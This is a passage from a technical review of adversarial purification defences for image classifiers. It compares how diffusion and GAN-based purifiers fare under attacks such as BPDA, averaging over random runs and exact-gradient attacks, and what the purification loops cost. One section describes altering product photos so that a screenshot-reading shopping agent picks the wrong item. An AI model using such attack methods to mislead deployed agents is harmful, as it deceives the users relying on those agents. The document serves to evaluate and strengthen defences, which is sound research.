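Here n is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. The diffusion model then denoises the image from that level, in about 100 steps for CIFAR-10. Each step removes some noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The classifier receives the final image.

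With the usual settings for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an attacker limited to 8/255 can move a pixel by only 0.063. The noise therefore swamps the attacker's pattern, but also fine detail in the image.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never increases the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between clean and attacked images. With enough noise, the two distributions become nearly the same. That similarity doesn't guarantee correct labels. If an attacker could turn every cat image into a dog image and vice versa, the two distributions might be identical before any noise was added.

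A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is the full norm of the attacker's perturbation plus terms that grow with the noise level, so it is tightest when there is no purification. Evidence that DiffPure is robust therefore has to come from experiments.

The energy-based defence that Hill, Mitchell and Zhu published in 2021 runs 1,500 Langevin steps and has no separate noising stage. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model, so steps towards lower energy should bring an input closer to real images. Hill et al. reported 54.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack using BPDA.

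### Averaging over random runs

Two runs of such a purifier on the same image can lead to different labels, so the attacker looks for a change that works on average. If T is the random purifier and f is the classifier, the target is the expected output F(x) = E[f(T(x))]. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates its gradient from H separate runs:

∇F(x) ≈ (1/H) · Σₕ ∇f(Tₕ(x)),

where Tₕ is the purifier with the h-th set of random draws.

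Suppose the derivative for one pixel is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. PGD uses only the sign of the derivative. A single run gives the correct sign 63% of the time, an average of five runs 77%, and an average of 20 runs 93%. The standard error of the average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs, each with a backward pass through the loop.

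Even when the gradient of every run is exact, the average over runs is still an estimate of the expected gradient. Checkpointing solves the memory problem but doesn't reduce the noise in this estimate, so a defender can increase the computation an attack needs by adding randomness as well as depth.

### Two faults in the first evaluation

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ limit of 8/255. They used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that had become the standard benchmark, with gradients from the adjoint method averaged over 20 runs. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy. In their comparison, the best adversarially trained model with the same architecture and no extra training data scored over five points lower.

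Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned both the gradients and the choice of attack. They replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process", in which the attacker backpropagates through a shorter loop that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker then tests the resulting image on the full defence. Their 40 GB graphics card could hold at most 20 steps. They also replaced AutoAttack with PGD, using 200 attack steps and 20 runs per gradient.

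The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy under each combination. The top-left figure is from Nie and colleagues, and the others are from Lee and Kim.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate process | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Changing only the attack didn't lower accuracy, changing only the gradient lowered it by about seven points, and changing both lowered it by almost 24. A benchmark attack designed for ordinary classifiers can evidently miss much of a random defence's weakness, even with reasonable gradients.

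Lee and Kim found a larger gap for GDMP, a diffusion purifier whose "guidance" pulls the image back towards the original input at each denoising step. The table shows GDMP's accuracy in per cent without guidance and with guidance based on each of two measures of distance from the input, squared error and structural similarity.

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD, surrogate process |
|---|---|---|---|
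| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Squared error | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Structural similarity | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Guidance helps on clean images because it preserves more of the input, but it also preserves more of the attacker's perturbation. It also gives the attacker's gradient a short path into every step, as in a projection loop. The difference hardly showed up under BPDA, because BPDA treats all three purifiers as the identity function on the backward pass.

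Correcting the gradient reversed the conclusion about SODEF, a defence that adds a neural ODE to an adversarially trained classifier. Under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, SODEF seemed to raise robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%. When Lee and Kim backpropagated through it directly, robust accuracy fell to 49.28%, lower than without SODEF.

### Exact gradients through the whole loop

Du and colleagues ran their checkpointed exact-gradient attack on three purifiers, using 510 CIFAR-10 images, an L∞ limit of 8/255, 100 attack steps and 20 runs per gradient. The purifiers were DiffPure, the energy-based defence with smooth activations, and a discrete diffusion model, which removes noise in a fixed series of steps instead of solving a differential equation. Both diffusion purifiers used 100 denoising steps.

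All figures below are percentages. Du and colleagues scored each image by averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 fresh runs. BPDA and the first exact-gradient attack used PGD with a fixed step size. The last column gives results for APGD, a version of PGD from AutoAttack that adapts its step size.

| Defence | No attack | BPDA | Exact gradient, PGD | Exact gradient, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
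| DiffPure | 93.33 | 86.08 | 41.76 | 42.75 |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.79 | 76.47 | 35.48 | 35.29 |
| Energy-based, smooth | 84.51 | 49.80 | 6.08 | 6.08 |

Attacks using the exact gradient lowered accuracy by 41 to 44 points more than BPDA did. This is strong evidence against the fourth premise of the Defense-GAN argument, that a gradient backpropagated through a long loop guides an attack poorly. BPDA probably did worse on the diffusion defences because a diffusion model, like a projection, keeps changes that look like image content and removes those that look like noise.

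The energy-based defence had by far the longest loop, at 1,500 steps, and the lowest robust accuracy. The three defences use different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of loop length, but the long loop didn't make up for that model's other weaknesses.

Du and colleagues compare the 6.08% that their smooth network scored under the exact-gradient attack with the originally reported 54.9%, which came from a different network. The fair comparison is with the 49.80% that the smooth network scored under BPDA. The original network uses leaky ReLUs, which leave the exact gradient no better than BPDA's. It still scored 53.5% when Du and colleagues retested it with BPDA, and they didn't break it.

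Exact gradients account for little of DiffPure's drop from 70.64% to about 42%. Lee and Kim had already lowered the figure to 46.84% with their surrogate process, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached 47.98% the same way. When Du and colleagues scored each image from a single run, DiffPure kept 43.53% under PGD and 45.69% under APGD. With 510 images, sampling error alone is about four points either way, so these results are hard to tell apart.

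An earlier test with exact gradients gave a similar result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, attacked DiffPure using checkpointing, 200 PGD steps and 20 runs per gradient, and reported 45.83% robust accuracy with 100 denoising steps. Because two groups have computed the full gradient and found robust accuracy in the low-to-mid forties, a coding error in either attack is a less likely explanation.

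Du and colleagues also ran the surrogate attack and measured 50.59% accuracy over 50 runs, which they count as eight points weaker than their own attack. Accuracy without an attack was only 87.06% in this test, compared with 93.33% for DiffPure, and they attribute the difference to the surrogate's denoising steps. The quality of the gradient may therefore not explain all eight points. The adjoint method was a much weaker attack, leaving 91.67% of a 100-image sample correctly classified.

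They repeated the exact-gradient attack on 100 images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with a limit of 4/255 and 50 attack steps. With a ResNet-50 classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy was 22%, compared with the 40.93% Nie and colleagues had reported. With a wider network, it was 34% instead of 44.39%. Because the sample was only 100 images, the 22% figure could be between about 15% and 31%, so the drop is real but its size is uncertain. Sun and colleagues had found 30.34% for the same type of classifier using surrogate gradients.

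### When an attack on a random defence counts as a success

An attacker who tries an image again and again will eventually see a wrong label by luck. Suppose a purifier fails on an image in 5% of its runs. If the attacker checks the label once after each of 100 attack steps and stops at the first mistake, the chance of recording a success is over 99%, even if the attack hasn't raised the failure rate at all.

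This problem affects the figures for DiffAttack, which Kang, Song and Li published in 2023. Du and colleagues write that DiffAttack saves memory by processing the loop in segments, and that it adds a loss term for how far the intermediate images deviate from their expected path. They call its gradients exact in one passage and approximate in others, so it is unclear how close the method comes to a full-gradient attack.

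Kang and colleagues reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure and 54.69% for the discrete diffusion defence. Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack, saved the attacked images and purified them again with fresh noise. Accuracy averaged over 50 runs was 61.57% for DiffPure and 67.65% for the discrete diffusion defence. Du and colleagues attribute much of this kind of discrepancy to reporting the first failure of the defence found during an attack.

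Taking a majority vote over many runs makes the more common result for each image, right or wrong, even more likely. If a purifier gets an image right in 60% of single runs, a vote over 50 runs gets it right about 90% of the time. If single runs are right only 40% of the time, the vote is right only about 6% of the time. Averaging the classifier's outputs, as Du and colleagues did, has much the same effect.

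The table gives accuracy in per cent under their exact-gradient PGD attack. The L2 limit is 0.5.

| Defence | L∞, one run | L∞, 50 runs | L2, one run | L2, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 43.53 | 41.76 | 70.00 | 77.65 |
| Discrete diffusion | 41.56 | 35.48 | 64.71 | 68.23 |
| Energy-based, smooth | 8.43 | 6.08 | 41.96 | 41.76 |

Averaging helped the attacker under the L∞ limit but both diffusion defences under the L2 limit. Reporting results under only one scoring rule could therefore make the same system look several points better or worse. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* that DiffBreak, an evaluation by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu that first appeared in 2024, uses a majority vote over several purified copies.

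Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure three times on the same 60 images to measure the effect of chance. When they scored each image from a single run, accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 runs per image, it was 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%, a spread of only two images.

The choice of images had a larger effect. The average over 50 runs was 56.67% on these 60 images but 41.76% on the full set of 510, under what appears to be the same attack. Repeating the purification can't correct for an easy sample, so small evaluations should have wide error bars even when they report many runs per image.

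### How much of the robustness comes from randomness

According to Lin, Guo and colleagues, Liu and co-authors argued in a 2024 preprint, later published at ICLR, that diffusion purification is robust mainly because of its randomness. One way to examine this is to compare a sampler that adds fresh noise at every denoising step with one that adds none. This comparison removes only part of the randomness, because the second sampler still starts from a randomly noised image.

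| Test of DiffPure | Attack | Fresh noise at each step | No fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint method | 70.64% | 39.86% |
| Sun and colleagues | PGD, surrogate process | 47.98% | 37.50% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, exact gradients | 45.83% | 41.21% |

The advantage of fresh noise shrinks from 31 points to about ten, then about five. The tests differ in other ways, including the exact samplers, so these gaps are only a rough guide. But the sampler without fresh noise scores about the same in every test, while the one with fresh noise scores much lower once the attack improves. Most of its original advantage probably arose because the weaker attack was ineffective against randomness.

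Lee and Kim also varied the number of denoising steps up to 20, using the same number for the attack and the defence. More steps made the defence more robust, particularly with the sampler that adds fresh noise, so some of the gain may come from the added noise rather than the length of the loop.

Robustness depends on the images a purifier was trained on, as well as on its depth and randomness. Du and colleagues tested discrete diffusion purifiers trained on different image sets, each in front of the same kind of CIFAR-10 classifier. Under the exact-gradient attack, robust accuracy was 7.65% with a purifier trained on photographs of food, 35.48% with one trained on CIFAR-10, and 37.89% with one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

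The food model was also less accurate without an attack, at 82.75% against 90.79%, but that eight-point difference can't explain a 28-point drop in robust accuracy. The drop fits better with the idea that a purifier helps when it has learned what the classifier's images look like. If an obstructed gradient were the main protection, a purifier with the same kind of loop should have kept more of the robust accuracy.

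### What the remaining accuracy shows

The 35% to 43% accuracy that the diffusion defences kept under attack is still an upper bound, because PGD can get stuck or stop too soon even with exact gradients. But an undefended classifier usually keeps almost no accuracy under this attack, so purification seems to provide some real protection, though less than its designers claimed.

Adversarial training is the natural comparison because it trades some accuracy for robustness without running a loop at test time. Lee and Kim tested a model that Gowal and co-authors had trained this way in 2021, with the same architecture as DiffPure's classifier. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 63.38% at the same L∞ limit, over 20 points higher than DiffPure's under exact gradients. Its accuracy on clean images is lower, at 87.51% compared with 93.33% for DiffPure averaged over 50 runs. Stronger adversarially trained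 models may have appeared since then, which would widen the gap in robustness.

DiffPure compares better with other models under the L2 limit of 0.5. The strongest comparable model in Lee and Kim's tests kept 78.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, and DiffPure kept 77.65% under exact gradients with 50 purification runs per image. With a single run it kept only 70%, so the comparison depends on whether the defender can purify every image many times.

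Adversarial training usually protects best against the kind of change used in training. Nie and colleagues emphasised that DiffPure isn't tied to one kind. In their tests, a model trained against L∞ changes kept 49.0% accuracy against such changes, 19.2% against L2 changes of length 1, and 4.8% against small spatial distortions. DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same changes. These DiffPure figures came from the evaluation method that overstated its L∞ robustness, so the real advantage is likely to be smaller. The L2 result from Du and colleagues suggests that some of the advantage is real.

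Diffusion purification made an adversarially trained classifier easier to attack in Lee and Kim's tests, although Nie and colleagues had reported that putting DiffPure in front of such a classifier improved robustness. Lee and Kim used five denoising steps in both the attack and the defence, few enough to differentiate directly. A larger version of Gowal's model had 69.03% accuracy under attack without purification, 58.24% with the usual amount of noise and 52.97% with twice as many noising steps. The drop may have occurred because the classifier hadn't been trained on purified images.

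Lee and Kim's own diffusion defence kept 89.38% accuracy against SQUARE, a random-search attack, and 55.82% against PGD with surrogate gradients. The attacker with more knowledge did much better, as expected, so one warning sign from Defense-GAN's results is absent here. But the defence's random outputs also hinder SQUARE, so its failure is only weak evidence that the gradient attack has found most of the adversarial examples.

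### How later papers test their purifiers

Designers of newer defences have mostly accepted that BPDA and AutoAttack are not enough, but many still use approximations that need less compute. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports results under PGD with only five runs per gradient and a five-step surrogate. In the single-pixel example above, cutting the runs from 20 to five means the attacker gets the gradient's sign wrong 23% of the time instead of 7%.

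*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) finds that adversarial training does better than purification under PGD with averaging, but worse under AutoAttack. Robustness normally means the worst result across attacks, as the paper notes, so a high AutoAttack score can't make up for a low PGD score.

Sun and colleagues also tested SSNI, their 2025 defence, mainly with the surrogate process. SSNI sets each image's noise level according to how far the image seems to lie from clean data. It raised DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked images by 3.58 points but its robust accuracy by only 0.65, about the size of the variation between repeated tests. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding less noise to clean images.

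Lee and Kim's own defence also needs an exact-gradient test. It purifies each image in eight rounds, with 470 denoising steps in total, and combines ten runs. It kept 55.82% accuracy under PGD, the best diffusion result in their L∞ comparison for that classifier, but their attacks differentiated only a shortened version of the loop. The checkpointed attacks on DiffPure suggest that the remaining error could be small, though a loop nearly five times as long may behave differently.

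Lin, Guo and colleagues tested purifiers for AI agents that read screenshots. Their agent sees a web-shop page with five products and must choose the one a shopper asked for. The attacker alters the photograph of a wrong product so the agent picks it. Each pixel can change by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable.

The diffusion purifier DC-4 takes four denoising steps and uses a higher noise level in parts of the page that draw the model's attention. A second purifier takes two steps and uses one fixed noise level. Against attackers who knew the agent's model but not its defence, DC-4 kept 87.5% accuracy and the two-step purifier kept 85.0%. When the attacker knew the defence and backpropagated through every denoising step with checkpointing, accuracy fell to 57.5% for DC-4 and 50.8% for the two-step purifier.

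They then checked whether the attack had run long enough. On 20 pages, they extended it from 60 to 180 steps and added a restart with a different attack. DC-4's accuracy fell by 2.5 points, but the fixed-noise purifier's fell by 15, from 95% to 80%. Accuracy on these pages was unusually high to begin with, and the 95% interval for the 15-point drop runs from 2.5 to 30 points, so the size of the effect on other pages is uncertain.

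Averaging over eight runs instead of two made no further difference to the fixed-noise purifier. The original attack had needed more steps, not a less noisy gradient. This purifier's loop has only two steps, so an attack can converge slowly even when depth isn't a problem. Du and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after about 20 attack steps, but showed this for only one image. Their robust accuracies might fall further if they continued the attack on the images still classified correctly.

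The other check looked for masked gradients by raising the attacker's limit on ten pages. Tripling the limit from 8/255 to 24/255 hardly helped the attacker: DC-4's accuracy went from 70% to 75% and the fixed-noise purifier's from 80% to 75%. At 128/255, accuracy fell to 30% and 35%, which shows that the gradients still carry useful information. The lack of change between 8/255 and 24/255 resembles one of the symptoms of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed, but with only ten pages it could easily be chance. Even a perfect attack might not reduce accuracy to zero, since the correct product's photograph stays on the page unaltered.

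## What the loop costs the defender

A defender has to run the loop on every input, including those nobody has attacked. That takes computing time and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Steps and starts in Defense-GAN

Samangouei and colleagues timed Defense-GAN on a single GeForce GTX Titan X graphics card. With one random start, an MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image took 0.137 seconds for 50 steps, 0.273 for 100 and 0.543 for 200, so the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, L. They considered these times acceptable for most applications.

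The table gives the time and accuracy for Model F on MNIST, with ten starts per image. The attack is black-box FGSM with a limit of 0.3. The times for more than 200 steps are extrapolated.

| Steps (L) | Seconds per image | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, black-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.09 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 50 | 0.17 | 95.7% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 0.34 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 200 | 0.68 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
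| 400 | about 1.4 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | about 2.7 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | about 5.4 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

Increasing the number of steps from 25 to 200 raised accuracy under attack by about 12.5 points. Another eightfold increase, to 1,600 steps, lowered it by 1.3 points, although accuracy on clean images kept rising.

Accuracy under attack falls if the loop runs too long, because it is copying the altered image, x + δ, and eventually also copies some of the attacker's pattern.

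The linear generator shows why this happens late. After L steps, its loop reproduces a share 1 − (1 − 2ηs²)ᴸ of any pattern in a direction that the generator stretches by s. With η = 0.1 and s = 1, the share is 99.6% after 25 steps. With s = 0.1, it is 5% after 25 steps, 33% after 200 and 96% after 1,600. If the broad shape of a digit lies mostly in directions with large s and much of the attacker's pattern lies in directions with small s, stopping early keeps the digit and leaves out most of the pattern. But the fine detail of a clean image probably also lies in directions with small s, so stopping early reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

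The late decline is clear only on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under the same attack peaked at 55.2% with 800 steps and was 53.4% with 1,600, a difference within measurement uncertainty.

The number of starts, R, has a larger effect than the number of steps. These figures are for the same classifier and attack, with L fixed at 100.

| Starts (R) | Seconds per image | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, black-box FGSM |
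|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 0.27 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 98.1% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 0.41 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

(The two tables give slightly different clean accuracies for 100 steps and ten starts, so a gap of a point means little.)

Twenty starts of 100 steps gave 94.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 92.1% for ten starts of 200, and finished sooner, although both take 2,000 gradient steps in total. The defender therefore did better here with more restarts than with longer runs. The unrolling argument doesn't explain this advantage, because restarts don't make the computation any deeper for an attacker who wants to differentiate it.

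Restarts add little waiting time only while the graphics card has spare capacity, and they still add computation. On a busy service that already fills its cards with images, most of the extra runs would add their full computing time.

Extra steps and starts also helped Samangouei and colleagues detect attacks, which they did by flagging images that were far from their final reconstructions.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

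Defense-GAN lowers accuracy only slightly on MNIST digits, which are easy for a GAN to copy, but much more on harder images. In *Invert and Defend* (2019), Lin, Samangouei and colleagues tested it on four datasets with no attack. Accuracy fell from 99% to 98% on MNIST, from 92% to 81% on Fashion-MNIST, from 97% to 89% on CelebA, and from 95% to 44% on CIFAR-10. They were proposing a faster successor to Defense-GAN and may have tuned the original less carefully, but Samangouei had helped design both.

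On CIFAR-10, this loss of accuracy is enough to make the defence less robust than the adversarially trained model in Lee and Kim's tests, which kept over 63% accuracy under attack. The defence labels only 44% of ordinary images correctly, and its robust accuracy can't be higher than that because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

Diffusion purifiers lose less accuracy. The table shows the accuracy that Du and colleagues measured with no attack. For ImageNet without purification, they give a single figure of 90%, which apparently applies to both classifiers.

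| Purifier and dataset | Classifier alone | One purification run | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 88.8% | 93.3% |
| Discrete diffusion, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 82.6% | 90.8% |
| Energy-based, smooth, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 75.9% | 84.5% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 90% | 75% | 77% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, wider network | 90% | 82% | 81% |

Averaging the classifier's outputs over many runs recovers some of the lost accuracy, because the average favours the more common answer. On the 510 CIFAR-10 images, the classifier lost 32 correct labels after a single DiffPure run, and averaging over 50 runs recovered 23 of them. But each run takes 100 denoising steps, so 50 runs take 5,000 steps per image. Fewer runs may be enough, since in a test on 60 images, DiffPure's clean accuracy was the same with 30 runs as with 50.

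On ImageNet, the extra runs made almost no difference. This could be chance, since there were only 100 images, or DiffPure may have removed the same important detail in every run.

*NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion purifier, points out that adversarial training is difficult on large datasets such as ImageNet because generating adversarial examples during training takes so much extra time. A purifier avoids retraining the classifier but adds computation to every prediction.

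### Nine defences and their running costs

A loop might be worth running if it made an already robust classifier more robust. Croce and colleagues tested this on nine defences that purify the input or adapt the model at test time. They attacked each defence on CIFAR-10, usually with 1,000 images, and compared it with the same classifier alone.

No single attack worked best against every defence. Most attacks used APGD, adding BPDA where they needed an approximate gradient and averaging over runs where the defence was random. Some transferred adversarial images made on the bare classifier, and the attack on one defence used RayS, a search that needs only the predicted labels.

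The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at an L∞ limit of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. It gives inference time as a multiple of the time the classifier takes alone.

| Defence | What it does at test time | Inference time | Classifier alone | Defence, as first reported | Defence, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Solves a differential equation on the classifier's features | 2× | 53.9 | 57.8 | 52.2 |
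| ATLD+ | Takes one step towards images that a trained detector accepts as clean | 4× | 7.7 | 65.1 | 12.6 |
| Anti-adversary | Takes two steps that raise confidence in the predicted label | 8× | 66.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |
| AID-Purifier | Moves the image until a detector rates it as unaltered | 40× | 49.3 | 52.7 | 43.8 |
| HD | Takes 20 steps that raise the summed loss over all labels | 46× | 63.0 | 65.7 | 61.0 |
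| Closed-loop control | Optimises corrections to internal activations | 59× | 0.0 | 34.5 | 5.6 |
| ADP | Denoises ten noisy copies in ten steps each | 176× | 0.0 | 69.7 | 33.7 |
| Contrastive purification | Takes 40 steps to restore natural image structure | 407× | 59.4 | 63.8 | 58.4 |
| Self-supervised purification | Takes five steps at each of eleven limits and keeps the best result | 518× | 0.0 | 51.0 | 3.7 |

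(The designers of closed-loop control had reported about 50%. Croce and colleagues had to train their own model and could reproduce only 34.5% under the original type of attack.)

Five of these defences (SODEF, anti-adversary, AID-Purifier, HD and contrastive purification) used a classifier that adversarial training had already made robust, and none improved it. Croce and colleagues conclude that four made it weaker, but three of those drops are one or two points, which could be chance in a test of 1,000 images. AID-Purifier's drop of 5.5 points is more convincing, and its drop was about as large on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

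AID-Purifier did help on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%. A longer attack cut this to 25.0%. But the classifier was unusually weak to begin with, and Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from ordinary adversarial training without a purifier.

ADP made the largest gain, raising an undefended classifier's robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%. It works much like a short diffusion purifier, and its result is close to those of the diffusion defences when they are attacked with exact gradients. However, it makes inference take 176 times as long and provides less robustness than an adversarially trained classifier does at normal speed.

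Defences that spent more time on each image were not generally more robust. Self-supervised purification was the slowest of the nine and kept only 3.7% accuracy. The slowdown multiples are rough because they depend on the hardware and the code, but no plausible correction would justify the extra time for so little accuracy.

The reported gains often came from how the designers ran the attack. SODEF's designers tested it on images that AutoAttack had produced against the classifier without SODEF. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial one, and that classifier was already robust, so most of the test images were unmodified. Croce and colleagues repeated the test with APGD, which always returns its strongest attempt, and SODEF's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

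The anti-adversary defence can't change the classifier's answers, except through rounding errors, because it only makes the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen. Its 79.2% accuracy was measured against attacks that rely on confidence scores, which the defence had flattened. Adversarial images made by attacking the undefended classifier reduced accuracy to 63.7%, both with and without the defence.

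The designers of closed-loop control had argued, much as Samangouei and colleagues did, that differentiating the optimisation was too difficult for an adaptive attack to be feasible. Croce and colleagues avoided this step by holding the corrections fixed on the backward pass and differentiating only the final classification. Their attack reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger version reduced it to 5.6%.

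A defender with spare computing time could use a larger classifier instead. Croce and colleagues also tested SODEF on a larger network, whose robust accuracy was 66.6% alone and 64.2% with SODEF. Judging by its depth and width, this network needs roughly five times the computation of the one in the table, which had 53.9% robust accuracy. Different training may explain part of the larger network's gain, but SODEF reduced accuracy on both networks.

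These measurements are also the source of a range that later papers repeat. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) write in *Robust Feature Inference* that adaptive defences multiply inference time by at least 2 and sometimes 500. The case study reports 2× for SODEF and 518× for self-supervised purification. Singh and colleagues propose a defence with no loop. They work out in advance which directions in the classifier's last layer of features are most robust, and build the projection onto those directions into the classifier's weights, so inference takes no longer than before.

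### Shorter loops

Designers who want to keep the loop have tried to shorten it. Lin and colleagues trained an encoder, a network that estimates the vector z that would generate a given image. Their version of Defense-GAN, InvGAN, starts its descent from this estimate, so it doesn't need random restarts.

The InvGAN paper measures speed as the number of starts multiplied by the number of steps, because times in seconds depend on the implementation. In its main defence tests, InvGAN used one start of 1,000 steps, half of Defense-GAN's original total of 2,000. But the 1,000 steps run one after another, so the loop is five times as deep as Defense-GAN's and could take longer on a GPU with spare capacity. InvGAN's clean accuracy was 88% on Fashion-MNIST, 66% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CelebA, higher than Defense-GAN's on all three.

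Most of that improvement may come from the encoder alone. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a classifier correctly labelled 44% of images reconstructed with 200 steps of ordinary descent. Accuracy was 59% when the encoder supplied z without any descent, and it stayed at 59% when 200 steps were added. Lin and colleagues kept the steps because they "offer security against common end-to-end attacks".

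Without the loop, the defence is f(G(I(x))), where I is the encoder. This is an ordinary network that an attacker can differentiate in one backward pass. Lin and colleagues used this gradient to attack the version with the loop, and reduced its Fashion-MNIST accuracy from 88% to 49%. The 49% figure is unlikely to be the worst case, because FGSM reduced the bare classifier's accuracy to 28%, although the two attacks may have had different limits.

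For their other tests, they followed the Defense-GAN and PixelDefend papers. They say end-to-end attacks in those papers were "either not considered or not successful", which leaves it unclear which was true of the original Defense-GAN experiments.

Diffusion purifiers have more to gain from a shorter loop. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure's inference time rises linearly with the noise level, since more noise takes more steps to remove, and they left faster sampling to later work. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports times for one CIFAR-10 image on an Nvidia V100, from 0.006 seconds at the lowest setting, which is probably the classifier with no purification, to 8.648 seconds at the highest. Its own method is slower still because it also computes a gradient of the classifier's confidence at every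 step.

One remedy is a sampler that takes fewer, larger steps. *VideoPure* (2025) compares such a sampler with other video purifiers on an Nvidia GeForce 3090. The defence score is an average over several models, datasets and attacks.

| Video purifier | Seconds | Average defence score |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, standard sampler | 37.8 | 70.6% |
| DiffPure, faster sampler | 3.0 | 49.8% |
| VideoPure | 8.5 | 82.3% |

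With the faster sampler, DiffPure ran over 12 times as fast but lost 21 points. VideoPure seems to avoid this trade-off, but its white-box tests include PGD with BPDA, an attack that made DiffPure look much more robust than it was on CIFAR-10.

Another remedy is distillation, which trains a network to do in one or a few steps what a diffusion model does in many. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) uses it because the computation otherwise grows with every denoising step. *DBLP* (2025) reports that a distilled purifier takes 0.2 seconds per image and calls this fast enough for real-time use.

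Fewer steps also make the defence easier to attack with exact gradients. An attacker can fit the full unrolled graph of a four-step purifier in memory, even without checkpointing. The forward and backward passes are also quick, so the attacker can take more attack steps and average over more runs. Any robustness in a fast purifier must therefore come from the cleaning itself or its randomness, rather than from the difficulty of unrolling.

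This makes a result like the video comparison hard to interpret. The slower version of DiffPure may clean better, or it may only be harder to attack. The faster sampler also normally adds no fresh noise between steps, and the absence of that noise was associated with lower robust accuracy in earlier tests of DiffPure. An evaluator could attack both versions with exact gradients, using checkpointing for the slow one. If the 21-point gap remained, the longer loop would probably be improving robustness, but if the gap mostly disappeared, the slower version's advantage would have come from weak attacks.

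An attacker can also use a fast approximation of the defence that the defender has chosen not to use. The InvGAN encoder is a differentiable approximation to the full projection, and an attacker could distil a slow diffusion purifier into a fast copy. That copy should usually work better than the identity function in the backward pass, because it can learn which changes the purifier removes.

### The cost of testing a loop

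A slow defence is also slow to evaluate. Du and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 experiments on four workstations, each with three 12 GB graphics cards. One experiment on 510 images took 4.5 days for the energy-based defence and nine days for DiffPure. At those rates, the full test set of 10,000 images would take about three months for the energy-based defence and six for DiffPure.

This encourages small samples. The sampling error is about four points, and halving it would take four times as many images and, for DiffPure, about 36 days. For ImageNet, Du and colleagues settled for 100 images and half as many attack steps.

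The loop's computing time also encourages weaker attacks. Du and colleagues needed about four minutes per image with a surrogate process and 18 with the exact gradient, on the same hardware. Sun and colleagues used a surrogate against GDMP, writing that it was "impossible to calculate the gradients of the full defense system". In one of its standard settings, GDMP runs four rounds of 36 denoising steps, or 144 in total. Du and colleagues differentiated through 1,500 steps on modest GPUs, so GDMP's gradients could have been calculated, and the obstacle was time or unfamiliarity with checkpointing.

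Even evaluators who set out to break these defences had to scale some of them down. Croce and colleagues cut the batch size for contrastive purification from 512 images to 50 to fit it on one graphics card, which may have weakened the defence. They built their attack on HD using a version that ran five steps instead of 20.

RobustBench, a leaderboard that compares robust classifiers under standard attacks, excludes models that optimise during inference because its attacks aren't reliable against them. Designers of such defences therefore have to choose the attacks themselves, as well as report the results.

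Some ways to reduce computation don't weaken the test. Du and colleagues store the attacked images and score them separately, so they can change the number of purification runs without repeating the attack. For the energy-based defence, attacking an image took 13 minutes and scoring it took 27 seconds.

Evaluators can also begin with attacks that need little computation. Croce and colleagues recommend testing the defence on adversarial images made against the bare classifier, and trying searches that use only the model's outputs. The transferred images alone removed the apparent gains of SODEF and the anti-adversary defence, with no need to compute gradients through either loop. Evaluators need to spend days on exact-gradient attacks only if a defence survives these tests.

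## Robustness or delay

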